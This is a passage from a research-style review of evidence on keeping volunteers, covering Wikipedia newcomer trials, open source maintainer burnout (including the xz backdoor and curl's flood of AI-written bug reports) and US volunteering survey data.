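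Two of the six tests were statistically significant in the preliminary analysis. Invited newcomers were more likely than the control group to make at least one edit three to four weeks after they registered (p = 0.048) and at least five edits between two and six months (p = 0.031). In both cases the relative difference was over 10%, so if 10% of the control group reached the threshold, at least 11% of the invited group did. Meta-Wiki does not give the underlying rates. In the final paper, *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) concluded that invitations improved both short-term and long-term retention.

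J. Nathan Matias and colleagues later got a different result on the French Wikipedia, with a much larger sample and a preregistered analysis. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) describes how they sent new accounts prewritten welcome messages, some of which offered help from a named person. Neither version changed the share of people who edited within a week or the time they spent editing.

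Matias and colleagues suggest that the Teahouse result may be a false positive. If an invitation did nothing, six independent tests would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, and neither Teahouse result would pass a strict correction for six tests (p below 0.008). That correction is too strict for measures that overlap this much, and at least five of the six differences favoured the invitation. The Teahouse therefore probably helps a little, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The French trial also tested something different, because its messages went to people who might never have edited, while the Teahouse invited people who had made five edits in two days and were more likely to have a question.

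### Why a popular tutorial changed nothing

The Wikipedia Adventure was a game that taught newcomers how to edit. Its missions covered citing sources, writing neutrally and talking to other editors, and players earned badges that showed experienced editors they were making an effort. Sneha Narayan and colleagues surveyed players, who enjoyed the game and said they had learned from it. The researchers then ran a randomised trial, described in the Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*. Over six months, neither being invited to the game nor playing it had a significant effect on how many edits newcomers made, how good those edits were or how often they contributed to discussions.

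With only 216 people in the control group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If playing made people edit 20% more, the invited group's average would rise by only about 4%, because just 22% of that group played. A difference that small is hard to detect when a few people make most of the edits. But the trial does rule out the possibility that the game could reverse Wikipedia's decline.

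Narayan and colleagues offer three explanations. The game was friendlier than the editors newcomers met afterwards. People may have enjoyed playing it without enjoying editing. And those who chose to play might have edited in much the same way without it. The first explanation fits what Halfaker and colleagues found. A tutorial can teach newcomers the rules without changing how anyone treats their next edit. A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, made a similar argument about a simpler editing tool, saying that even after a better start, newcomers are "still likely to get negative feedback and leave".

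The survey couldn't have shown any of this, because it recorded what people who had chosen to play thought of the game. Feedback forms at the end of AI safety courses collect roughly the same information. High ratings are poor evidence that a course changes what people do next.

### Recognition

The best evidence that a small gesture can keep volunteers comes from the German Wikipedia. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with respected editors to create an award for newcomers, the "Edelweiss with Star". Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, about 3,000 people made their first edit to an article. Software and then a manual check narrowed each month's group down to around 370 who deserved some recognition, and 150 of those, chosen at random, got the award. Winners received a picture and a message on their user page, and their pseudonyms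 appeared on a public list. The award had no cash value and was unlikely to help anyone's career.

In the following month, 42% of the winners made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the others. The gap was smaller for edits to articles, at 36% against 32%. In the first three months after the award, 52% of winners and 47% of the others were active. In the fourth quarter the figures were 26% and 23%, and by the fifth the difference of one or two points was no longer statistically significant. The first-month effect amounts to one extra active editor for every 14 awards, and the fourth-quarter effect to one for every 33. Some of the later difference may come from higher awards, which the organisers gave to selected earlier winners rather than at random.

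Unlike the tutorial, the award came after newcomers had done real work, and it showed them that established members valued that work. Winners were more likely to take part in discussions with other editors (19% against 13%), which suggests that they felt more like members of the community. One wrote that they had meant only to make occasional corrections but were now working on a first article. Gallus can't separate this sense of belonging from a wish for status or the pleasure of being noticed.

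Gallus also warns against relying on one surprising result. If only one in 20 ideas like this works, a statistically significant finding has only about a 50% chance of being true, even in a trial of this size. Bayer mentions another trial by Matias's laboratory, in which thanking new editors raised retention but not the time they contributed. That supports the idea that recognition helps keep new editors, but suggests it may not get much more work from them.

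A small organisation would find this trial hard to copy. It worked partly because people who missed out didn't know that the award existed. In a volunteer project with 30 members, everyone would notice who had been passed over, and the award would lose its value if everybody got one.

### Easy tasks

Newcomers to Wikipedia, like those in open source, often don't know what to work on. The Wikimedia Foundation's newcomer homepage suggests articles that need simple improvements, such as extra links or copy-editing, and lets people choose topics they like. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, tested the homepage between February and May 2021. They gave it to a random 80% of new accounts and counted only edits that survived for 48 hours.

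In the control group, 23.1% of people edited an article or its discussion page within a day of registering. The homepage raised this by roughly 0.6 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on whether people came back on another day within two weeks, whether they were still editing up to six months later, or how much they edited. According to Bayer, the foundation had earlier reported that suggested tasks improved retention, but this larger trial did not confirm this finding.

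The estimate of the participation effect helps explain why. People who did the suggested tasks made fewer edits of their own choosing, so the tasks largely replaced work they would have done anyway. The homepage also distracted the roughly 26% of newcomers who were in the middle of an edit when they registered, making them less likely to finish one. The foundation has since changed the design so that these people don't hear about the homepage until they have saved their edit.

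The homepage had the largest effect on people who had registered only to read. Among those who had never edited, 3.8% of the control group made an edit that wasn't reverted. The homepage raised the odds by about half, which would take the rate to nearly 6%. An easy task can show people that they are able to contribute, but in this trial it didn't give them a reason to continue.

### A reply from a mentor

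The homepage also assigns each newcomer a volunteer mentor at random. Zhou and colleagues studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers on the English Wikipedia sent their mentors between May 2021 and April 2026. About 23% of the newcomers never got a reply. Replies weren't assigned at random, so the researchers compared newcomers who got one with similar newcomers who didn't, using 164 characteristics measured before the question, including past edits and the wording of the question.

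People who got a reply were more likely to edit an article in the next 14 days, but this adjustment cut the difference from 4.6 percentage points to 1.8 (22.2% against an estimated 20.3%). So about 60% of the apparent benefit came from differences between the newcomers who get replies and those who don't. The open source figures on unanswered messages are probably inflated in the same way.

Even the estimate of 1.8 points may be too high. People edit most in the hours after they ask, so the result depends on when the 14 days begin for someone who never got a reply. When Zhou and colleagues measured both groups from the same moment, the estimate fell to between 0.8 and 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also found little lasting effect. Over the following year, the only later difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was a 1.5-point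 increase, with a reply, in the share of people who made at least one edit between six and 12 months after it.

The benefit of a reply varied with the type of question. A reply was associated with 3.4 points more editing for questions about rules and 2.4 points more for specific how-to questions, but it had no detectable effect for the 13.5% of newcomers who didn't know what to work on. A short answer can remove an obstacle for someone who already has a goal, but it is much harder to give someone a goal. Among newcomers who got a reply, those whose answers came faster or kept to the question edited more, although this may just reflect good mentors doing both.

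The trials suggest a similar pattern. The award and probably the Teahouse improved retention, and both were for people who had already made several edits. The French welcome message and the homepage went to newcomers in general, and neither improved retention. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Wikipedia Adventure also screened its newcomers and didn't improve retention. Still, a project with few mentors will probably keep more people if it concentrates on those who have already done a little work rather than spreading the same effort over everyone who signs up.

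### From an edit to a research project

Most of these trials count someone as retained after a single edit, which can take less than a minute, and an award or a kind reply can be enough to prompt one. Spending six months on a research question is a much larger decision, which depends on money, free time, ability and finding a supervisor. A seven-point gain on Wikipedia therefore doesn't mean that a certificate would keep another 7% of research fellows. The small effects of mentoring on Wikipedia also don't show that mentoring does little for researchers, since a fellow gets months of it and these newcomers mostly got one message.

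AI safety programmes can copy Wikipedia's experimental method more safely than its results, but most have too few participants to run such experiments themselves. A trial needs about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 42%, and about 8,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20.3% to 22.1%.

The people programmes turn away are a much larger group. SPAR had 6,000 applications for its mid-2026 round. It could send a random half of the rejected applicants a specific next step, such as a small task from a volunteer project with someone ready to review it, and send the other half the usual email. With about 2,500 people in each group, SPAR would probably detect a rise from 5% to 7% in the share doing AI safety work a year later, as long as it looked everyone up instead of relying on a survey.

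## Open source maintainers: burnout and leaving

Most ways of helping newcomers take up the time of people who already know the project, who in open source are the maintainers. Maintainers review code, answer questions, sort bug reports, fix security flaws, publish new versions and settle arguments. *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects*, by Geiger, Howard and Irani, draws on interviews with contributors and maintainers about how this work changes as a project grows.

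The load rises with the number of users, who can install a program without anyone's help. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 reports a problem each year and each report takes half an hour to handle. A program with 10,000 users then needs five hours of this work a year. A program with a million users needs 500 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job, and may still have only one maintainer. Newcomers also add to the load before they reduce it. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) mentions repeated questions about how to get started and duplicate bug reports, and predicts that participants will increasingly outnumber the maintainers who feel responsible for a project.

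### Why established contributors stop

Burnout is exhaustion, detachment from the work and a sense of reduced effectiveness, caused by prolonged work stress. Maintainers can burn out without leaving, and they can leave even if they enjoy the work because a new employer gives them no time for it. A lighter workload may prevent burnout, but it won't stop people changing jobs.

For the 2019 study *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues looked for people who had made at least 100 commits in each of three consecutive six-month periods and then five or fewer in the next. They emailed 702 of these people to ask why they had cut back, and 151 (21.5%) gave usable answers.

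About 70% of them gave at least one reason related to work or education. The most common reason was a new job that didn't support open source (37 people), followed by a change of role or project (25), lost interest (24) and a lack of time for personal reasons (23). Only 16 mentioned a lack of peer support. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 categories, none of which was burnout.

This doesn't show that burnout is rare, because an exhausted person might well write "lost interest" or "no time" to a stranger. The study also covered only people who stopped suddenly, and a sudden stop fits a change of job better than a slow decline. Ten of the 151 had moved to another platform.

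Miller and colleagues then checked the job explanation against public CVs, comparing 103 people who had stopped with 103 who had kept going. People who had started or ended a job or course in the past year had about 2.5 times the risk of stopping. Spending an above-average share of time on support work, such as handling bug reports and pull requests, had no statistically significant effect, although a sample of 206 could easily be too small to detect one.

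Other studies also found that people often stop contributing, for a time or for good, because of their lives outside the project. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) asked core developers why they had taken breaks, and about 80% of the reasons were personal and 20% concerned the community. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) studied Astropy, a collection of software for astronomers, and found that people left mostly because their work had changed or because the project demanded too much expertise. Some Google Summer of Code contributors stopped as soon as the programme ended.

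Leaving is often temporary. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped for a year or more. Developers who abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of coming back. A maintainer who leaves for a demanding job may return when the job ends, so it's worth keeping in touch.

### Unpaid work and thoughts of quitting

Burnout plays a larger role in surveys of people who still maintain projects. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of businesses using their software, ran its third survey in mid-2024. Grams reports that 60% of respondents had quit or considered quitting (*Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*). Lippert reports that of the 437 respondents, 22% had quit and 38% were considering it (*Many open source maintainers quit*).

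The 22% is not an attrition rate, because it counts quitting at any time and someone who quits one project may still maintain others. The survey probably also misses maintainers who have left open source altogether, and people chose whether to answer it. The combined figure was 59% in 2021 and 58% in 2023, which gives no sign that maintainers were becoming more likely to quit in the years before coding agents became common.

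Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* gives the reasons from the previous survey. Among the 58% who had quit or considered it, 54% cited other priorities in life and work, 51% cited loss of interest and 44% cited burnout (they could choose several reasons). Burnout was therefore a factor for about a quarter of all respondents, far more than Miller and colleagues' results suggest, but Tidelift's figure includes people who only thought about quitting.

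Most open source maintainers are unpaid. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 44% of respondents in 2024 were unpaid and would like to be paid, while 16% were unpaid and preferred it that way. Only 12% earned most or all of their income from maintenance. Half disliked the lack of pay, 48% felt unappreciated (up from 40% in 2021), and 43% said the work added to their stress.

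Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open source, surveyed more than 500 maintainers and found a lower share who were unpaid but wanted to be paid. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* puts that share at a third, with another third earning something but not a living. The agency ran the survey to help design a paid fellowship, as Swillus explains in *What open source maintainers shared with us*, so people who hoped for funding had an extra reason to respond.

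### How hostile messages wear people down

Miranda Heath, a psychology researcher, spent five months in 2025 studying the causes of burnout in open source. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* says she read the academic literature, analysed 57 articles, posts and other pieces by the community, and interviewed seven developers. Sentry, a software company, funded the work through the Open Source Pledge, its campaign to get businesses to pay maintainers.

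Heath, in *Burnout in Open Source*, identifies six causes: difficulty getting paid, the workload, unrewarding tasks, toxic behaviour, an excessive sense of responsibility and pressure to prove oneself. Because she chose material about burnout, her report can explain how it happens but can't show how common it is among maintainers. The 73% she cites is the share of software developers in general who have burned out at some point in their careers.

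Her account of hostility starts with users who treat a free program as a service they have bought. They demand fixes and sometimes insult the maintainer, who often feels guilty about leaving requests unanswered. One Tidelift respondent said users called his project dead while he was dealing with debts, a full-time job and the death of a parent.

In a 2026 talk, Heath described how this can get worse. Exhausted people find it harder to control their emotions, so maintainers may become rude themselves. Rude discussions take longer to resolve and put newcomers off, which leaves fewer people to do more work. Businesses may also see a hostile project as risky to fund. Heath draws on research for several of these links but hasn't measured how often projects go through the whole cycle. Projects still have a good reason to deal with abuse early, because the harm isn't limited to the person who receives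 it.

### When a project loses its main developers

How much a departure matters depends on who is left. The *truck factor* is the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) calculated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by finding the smallest group who were the main contributors to at least half the files. That group was one person in 57% of the projects.

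A project counted as abandoned when all its main developers had stopped committing code for at least a year. This had happened at some point to 315 projects (16% of the sample), usually in their first two years. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting at least one new main developer, and in 86% of the recoveries one person was enough. The other 187, about one in ten of the whole sample, had not replaced their main developers.

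These are shares over each project's whole life, not yearly rates. They may be too low, because the researchers chose projects that were popular at the time of the study and left out any labelled as unmaintained. The truck factor is based on who wrote the code, so it can miss someone who writes little but reviews everything. A volunteer AI safety project would do better to ask whose departure would stop the next release or course.

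Projects that recover usually do so quickly. Of the recoveries, 64% came within a year of the loss and another 23% in the second year. People who had never contributed before the loss helped rescue 48% of the surviving projects.

Avelino and colleagues also emailed the new main developers, and 33 replied (24%). Just over half of those who explained their motives were already using the software. Twelve of 29 said friendly and active owners or members had helped them. Seven of 27 named lack of time as a barrier, and five named trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code. A departing maintainer can prevent the permission problem by giving someone access before leaving, but needs to know whom to trust.

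### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in nearly every version of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it for years, mostly alone and without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches.

In spring 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere began to complain on the project's mailing list about slow progress. One wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, reminded people that the project was an unpaid hobby, and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaints continued. By early 2023, Tan was merging changes and publishing releases.

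In February 2024, Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, and the backdoor would have let anyone with the right key run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux and versions that update continuously.

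Grams describes the affair as a multi-year hacking effort against Collin, and the accounts that complained were probably part of it. The attack worked because it looked like the usual way of becoming a maintainer. A newcomer did small jobs well for months, earned trust and offered to share the work. An overworked maintainer has good reason to accept such an offer and little energy to check who is making it. But a well-rested maintainer might also have trusted someone after more than two years of good work, so it's hard to say how much burnout contributed.

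### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

Ingress NGINX directed web traffic to programs running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) describes the tool as critical infrastructure for about half of cloud native environments (systems built to run on cloud services). Yet for years only one or two people developed it, in their spare time.

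In 2024 the maintainers of Ingress NGINX announced plans to wind it down and build a replacement, but few people came forward to help with either. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced in November that maintenance would end the following March. Two months before the deadline, Kubernetes' steering and security committees told users to move off it immediately and pointed out that the project had publicly asked for help for years.

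After March, users would get no more fixes, even for security flaws. Existing copies would keep working, so anyone who ignored the warnings might notice nothing until an attacker found a flaw. Some users were better prepared. The physics laboratory CERN had already added several alternatives over the years to fill gaps in what each could do, according to CNCF's *Ingress NGINX retirement experience from end users* (2026).

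The new maintainers in Avelino and colleagues' survey had often been users first, but Ingress NGINX had a huge number of users and was still retired. Each company that relied on it could hope that another would pay someone to help. Retiring it openly forced a lot of people to do unplanned work, but for a project with no trusted successor, an announced end date is probably safer than giving control to whoever offers to take it.

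### AI-written code and bug reports

Coding agents make it much quicker to write a contribution, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for declared AI involvement in 5,682 code repositories behind widely used software. The share of commits that declared it rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The real share must be higher, since many people don't declare their use of AI. These figures also leave out contributions that maintainers rejected.

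The foundation that hosts Kubernetes surveyed maintainers of cloud software (CNCF, 2026). They were particularly worried about security flaws, licences and large numbers of low-effort pull requests. Over half wanted contributors to always disclose AI use, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases.

Disclosure rules seem hard to enforce, judging by what happened at curl, a tool for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project paid people who found security flaws, and in 2025 it received a growing number of convincing but false reports written with AI. In a talk reported by LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said that a form asking whether people had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also said that banned users could open new accounts and that public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying for reports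 on 1 February 2026.

Submissions fell at first, though curl also changed reporting platforms at about that time. By April, the volume of reports had replaced false reports as the project's problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all were written with AI. He put the share describing real vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as before AI. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

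Better reports made the work harder. A maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense in a minute, but a detailed report needs checking. If the flaw is real, somebody must write a fix, find when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), more than one report arrived each day. At that rate, the team would confirm about one vulnerability a week and investigate about six other reports. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the reports. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was worried about his colleagues.

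AI tools had also helped curl, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year, and the project uses them alongside human reviewers to check new code. But their findings still need checking. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one.

In July 2026 curl refused all vulnerability reports for the month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The team feared a surge of reports in August, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed low-severity flaw (*Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026). That is close to the daily rate in May, so people didn't seem to have saved up their reports during July.

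A month off gave curl's maintainers a rest but didn't change how many flaws people could find with AI. A few days before its next release, which fixed ten vulnerabilities, curl had to stop assessing reports again, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 5 September 2026. By October, 22 more vulnerabilities were waiting to be announced. One was serious enough for the team to bring the release forward, Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

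Another problem Heath sees with AI-written code is that AI does the creative part of the work, while the maintainer looks for mistakes in code that seems competent. She has since begun a follow-up study of how AI makes burnout worse and how it might help (Heath, 2026).

### What is known about the remedies

The evidence on remedies is much weaker than the evidence from Wikipedia's experiments, because it consists mostly of surveys and individual cases.

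Pay is the most popular proposal. In Tidelift's survey, 26% of paid maintainers worked alone, compared with 61% of unpaid ones. Money may attract help, but larger projects may also find it easier to raise money, and Grams says the survey can't separate these explanations. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports a similar link between pay and security work. It also reports that only 3% of maintainers had received money from foundations and 1% from governments.

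The Open Source Pledge asks companies for at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Heath said the pledge had directed over $3 million to maintainers in a year. That would pay 30 people $100,000 each, which is useful, but 30 is very few compared with the number of projects that businesses rely on.

Some projects are also losing income because of AI. Heath gives the example of Tailwind, a toolkit for designing websites, which sold extra features to people who came to read its documentation. When revenue fell, its founder laid off most of his staff. He then declined a request to make the documentation easier for AI systems to read, and some users accused him of betraying open source.

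Pay doesn't remove the other reasons for leaving. Stenberg has worked full-time on curl since 2019 and was still overwhelmed in 2026. He wanted enough money to hire more developers. In Miller and colleagues' simpler model, which left out job changes, people who worked mainly in office hours (and were therefore more likely to be paid) had about 1.6 times the risk of stopping. Employers can also end the work they pay for. Heath adds that maintainers may burn out faster if funders take away their control over what they do. A grant that pays for a second maintainer and leaves technical decisions to the project therefore looks more promising than a larger payment to one exhausted person.

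Sharing maintenance protects a project when somebody leaves, and Avelino and colleagues' results suggest that one committed person can be enough to keep a project going. But the xz case shows why a new maintainer shouldn't be able to publish unreviewed changes. That rule is hard to apply when a project has only one maintainer, so the group behind SLSA, a set of software security standards, removed mandatory two-person review from its first full version.

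Closing a project to outsiders takes effect immediately and needs no money. A maintainer can refuse unsolicited code, stop taking reports for a month or accept work only from people they know. The curl pause suggests that a break can give a tired team some rest without a rush of work afterwards, but it's only one case, and flaws that people would have reported in July may have gone unfixed for longer. A project that stays closed will also have trouble replacing its maintainers, since many of the people who rescued abandoned projects had never contributed before. A short pause with a published end date avoids most of that problem.

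## American charities: why a third of volunteers do not return

A common claim, based on a US government survey of tens of thousands of households, is that one volunteer in three does not return the next year. The survey did not measure how many volunteers leave a particular charity, but some writers take the figure as a sign that charities treat volunteers badly.

### Where the figure comes from

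Eisner, Grimm and colleagues (2009), in *The New Volunteer Workforce*, reported that 61.2 million Americans volunteered in 2006 and that 21.7 million of them (35%) gave no time to any charity in 2007. Of those who volunteered in 2005, 32% had stopped the following year. The authors worked at the Corporation for National and Community Service, a federal agency now called AmeriCorps. The agency had already published the result in a report, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy covered in *Volunteers Fail to Return to Many Charities, a New Study Finds* (2008).

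The data come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of 50,000 to 60,000 households, mainly about employment. Every September from 2002 to 2015, interviewers also asked whether people had volunteered through or for an organisation in the past year. They counted occasional work, and asked a second question to remind people of things they might have done for children's schools or youth groups. *Social Connectedness and Generosity* (Dietz, 2024) gives the wording. About half the households answered in two consecutive Septembers, so researchers could check which of the first year's volunteers volunteered again.

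Volunteering for any organisation counted as returning. Someone who left a food bank and then helped at one school fair counted as retained, so a typical charity could be losing well over a third of its volunteers each year. But the figure also exaggerates how many people give up volunteering for good, because someone who took a year off after having a baby counted as lost. So did someone who left a charity but went on helping neighbours. In 2023, 54% of Americans helped their neighbours, according to AmeriCorps' *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024).

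Forgotten volunteering also pushes the figure up. One member of a household could answer for another, and an afternoon's volunteering is easy to forget. If every volunteer carried on but 10% went unreported in the second year, the survey would show 10% attrition. On the other hand, interviewers went back to the same addresses and lost track of people who had moved. Those people are probably more likely than others to have stopped volunteering, which would push the figure down.

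*Keeping Baby Boomers Volunteering* (Foster-Bey, Grimm and Dietz, 2007) used the same data for 2002 to 2006, but only for people born by 1964. Yearly attrition averaged 31% among baby boomers (born 1946–1964) and 29% among older people. The paper calls this a problem because average employee turnover in 2006 was about 23%. But turnover includes workers who move to another employer, whereas volunteers who move to another charity are not counted as lost. A fairer comparison would be with people who leave paid work altogether.

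New volunteers replaced most of those who stopped. Of every 1,000 baby boomers, about 360 volunteered in the first year. About 112 of them stopped and 92 other people began, which left 340 volunteers in the second year. Eisner and colleagues estimate that charities lost $38 billion worth of labour in a year. They valued the 1.9 billion hours that departing volunteers had given at $20 each, without subtracting anything for the people who replaced them.

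### What newer data show

In *A Less Charitable Nation*, Dietz and Grimm (2019) extended the year-to-year comparison to 2014–15. The share of volunteers who returned fell between 2005 and 2006, then began falling year after year in 2010–11. The share of non-volunteers who started volunteering followed the same pattern. In 2015, 24.9% of adults volunteered, down from 28.8% in 2003–2005.

Volunteering fell further during the pandemic and then partly recovered. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) reported that 28.3% of Americans had volunteered through an organisation in the year before the 2023 survey, up from 23.2% in 2021 but 1.7 percentage points below the pre-pandemic level. These are shares of the whole population, so they can rise because more volunteers return or because new people start.

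Researchers can no longer separate the two in the old way, because the survey now asks about volunteering only every other year and an address stays in the sample for 16 months at most, so no household answers the questions twice. The 2025 results came out on 1 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) lists how many people volunteer and how often among its measures, but not how many return. The one-in-three figure describes people who volunteered in 2006.

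### Who came back

Return rates varied a lot with how much time people gave and which tasks they did. The figures below, from Foster-Bey and colleagues, are the shares of each group who volunteered again the next year. The task figures cover only the roughly half of volunteers who did a single kind of work for their main organisation.

| Volunteering in the first year | Baby boomers who returned | Older people who returned |
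|---|---|---|
| 1–14 hours | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| 15–49 hours | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| 50–99 hours | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| 100–499 hours | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| 500 hours or more | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| General labour or transport | 55.6% | 52.2% |
| Fundraising | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| Collecting, preparing or serving food | 58.8% | 69.3% |
| Coaching, teaching or mentoring | 70.3% | 66.2% |
| Professional or management work | 74.8% | 76.5% |

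Foster-Bey and colleagues suggest that commitment leads to more commitment, and they advise charities to involve people more deeply. But keen people give more hours from the start, just as keen newcomers to open source do more in their first month. Leaving early also reduces a volunteer's total hours. Someone who started in October and quit in November had few hours to report the following September, ten months after leaving.

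People who volunteered for more than one organisation were also more likely to return. Among baby boomers, 62.4% of those with one organisation returned, compared with 76.7% of those with two. Greater commitment isn't needed to explain the difference, because someone with two organisations counts as lost only if they leave both. If people left each organisation independently at the one-organisation rate of 37.6%, only 14% of those with two would leave both and 86% would return, which is more than actually did.

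The differences between tasks are harder to dismiss. Eisner and colleagues argue that charities waste skilled people on manual work. They describe a Catholic Charities thrift shop that had planned to have volunteers from the consulting firm Deloitte sort clothes. The volunteers advised the shop on selling instead, and its average monthly revenue rose by 20%. This is a good argument for using people's skills, but it isn't evidence about retention. Charities tend to give management work to people they already trust, while a lot of general labour happens at one-day events that nobody expects to lead to more volunteering. A task that puts off one group can also suit another, as the figures for food show.

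It also mattered who had asked people to volunteer. Baby boomers asked by someone at the organisation returned at a rate of 70.5%, compared with 53.9% of those asked by a boss or employer. The gap was much smaller among older people. Volunteers who had approached an organisation themselves were only slightly more likely to return than those who had been asked (69.6% against 68.3% among baby boomers). A project that takes only people who come forward on their own is therefore unlikely to improve retention much, and it gives up the personal request, which Dietz considers the most persuasive kind of appeal.

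Changes at home made a large difference. Only 54.4% of baby boomers with a new child in the household returned, compared with 73.3% of those who had children at home in both years. People who left the workforce also returned at a lower rate (60.5%). People whose working hours had increased were slightly more likely to return than those whose hours had fallen, so free time can't be the whole explanation.

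### Nine management practices

Grimm told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who volunteer often "have an experience that just is not very satisfying". Hager and Brudney's *Volunteer Management Practices and Retention of Volunteers* (2004) cites a 1998 study for the UPS Foundation in which two-fifths of volunteers had at some time left an organisation because of poor management. In Britain, however, NCVO, a membership body for charities in England, reports in *Volunteer retention* that few former volunteers blamed their experience and many gave practical reasons. Both findings can be true, because the UPS study covers every reason a volunteer had ever had for leaving any organisation. People may also give a polite reason instead of a less polite one.

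Hager and Brudney studied volunteer retention from the charities' side. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, sampled 2,993 charities from those that had filed a tax return showing at least $25,000 in yearly income. In 2003 its interviewers telephoned the person who knew most about each charity's volunteers. Of the charities sampled, 69% responded, and 1,354 of those that took part used volunteers. Interviewers asked about nine recommended practices and what share of the volunteers from a year earlier were still involved.

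| Practice | Charities using it to a large degree | Association with retention |
|---|---|---|
| Regular supervision and communication | 67% | Lower |
| Liability insurance for volunteers | 46% | None found |
| Records of volunteer numbers and hours | 45% | None found |
| Screening volunteers and matching them to tasks | 45% | Higher |
| Written policies and job descriptions | 44% | None found |
| Recognition, such as award ceremonies | 35% | Higher |
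| Yearly measurement of volunteers' impact | 30% | Not tested |
| Training for volunteers | 25% | Higher |
| Training for staff who work with volunteers | 19% | None found |

Hager and Brudney note that the three practices associated with higher retention all improve the work for volunteers, while insurance and paperwork mainly serve the charity. The associations are small, with standardised coefficients of 0.09 for recognition and 0.06 each for training and screening. Assuming a plausible standard deviation of 25 percentage points in retention rates across charities, retention would be about five points higher at charities that did a lot to recognise volunteers than at otherwise similar charities. The other two practices would each be associated with retention about three points higher. The significance threshold was also lenient, at p < 0.10.

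Age mattered far more. Charities with a larger share of volunteers under 24 had lower retention, with a coefficient of −0.36. Young people move for study and work, and have had less time to settle. A volunteer AI safety project made up mostly of students is therefore likely to lose more of its volunteers than a charity run by retired people, even if it treats them just as well.

Small charities kept more of their volunteers than large ones. Retention was also higher where volunteers recruited others in person, and lower where staff or board members were indifferent to volunteers. The share of time a paid employee spent managing volunteers made no detectable difference.

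The median charity reported keeping 80% of its volunteers. This seems to contradict the lower census figures, because anyone who returns to the same charity has also returned to volunteering. Managers may have guessed too high, but they were also answering a different question. If a charity has 40 regulars who all stay and 60 people who each help for one day and don't return, nearly everyone there on most days is a regular. The manager can then accurately say that almost all the volunteers from a year ago are still involved, even though only 40 of the 100 people who volunteered during that year returned. A project that reports a retention rate needs to say whether its starting group includes people who turned up only once.

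### Why the survey can't show cause

The Urban Institute interviewed each charity once, so the survey can't show whether a practice came before or after good retention. Hager and Brudney don't conclude that supervision drives volunteers away. Heavy-handed supervision might make volunteering feel like a job, but a charity that is losing volunteers may also respond by supervising them more closely. The more welcome results have the same problem, since a charity with many loyal volunteers has more reason to hold an award ceremony.

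Good managers could also explain several of the associations between practices and retention, because they may train and thank volunteers and also be pleasant to work for. The statistical model compares charities that are similar in size and other recorded ways, but nobody recorded whether the manager was pleasant. The same person also described a charity's practices and estimated its retention, so an optimist would tend to give high answers to both.

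Eisner and colleagues attribute the loss of a third of volunteers to poor management, which goes much further than this evidence allows. A charity with many branches could test a practice properly by introducing it in half of them, chosen at random, and comparing how many volunteers returned. Recognition has the best support of the nine practices, mainly because Gallus ran a randomised trial of awards on the German Wikipedia.

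### What volunteers want from the work

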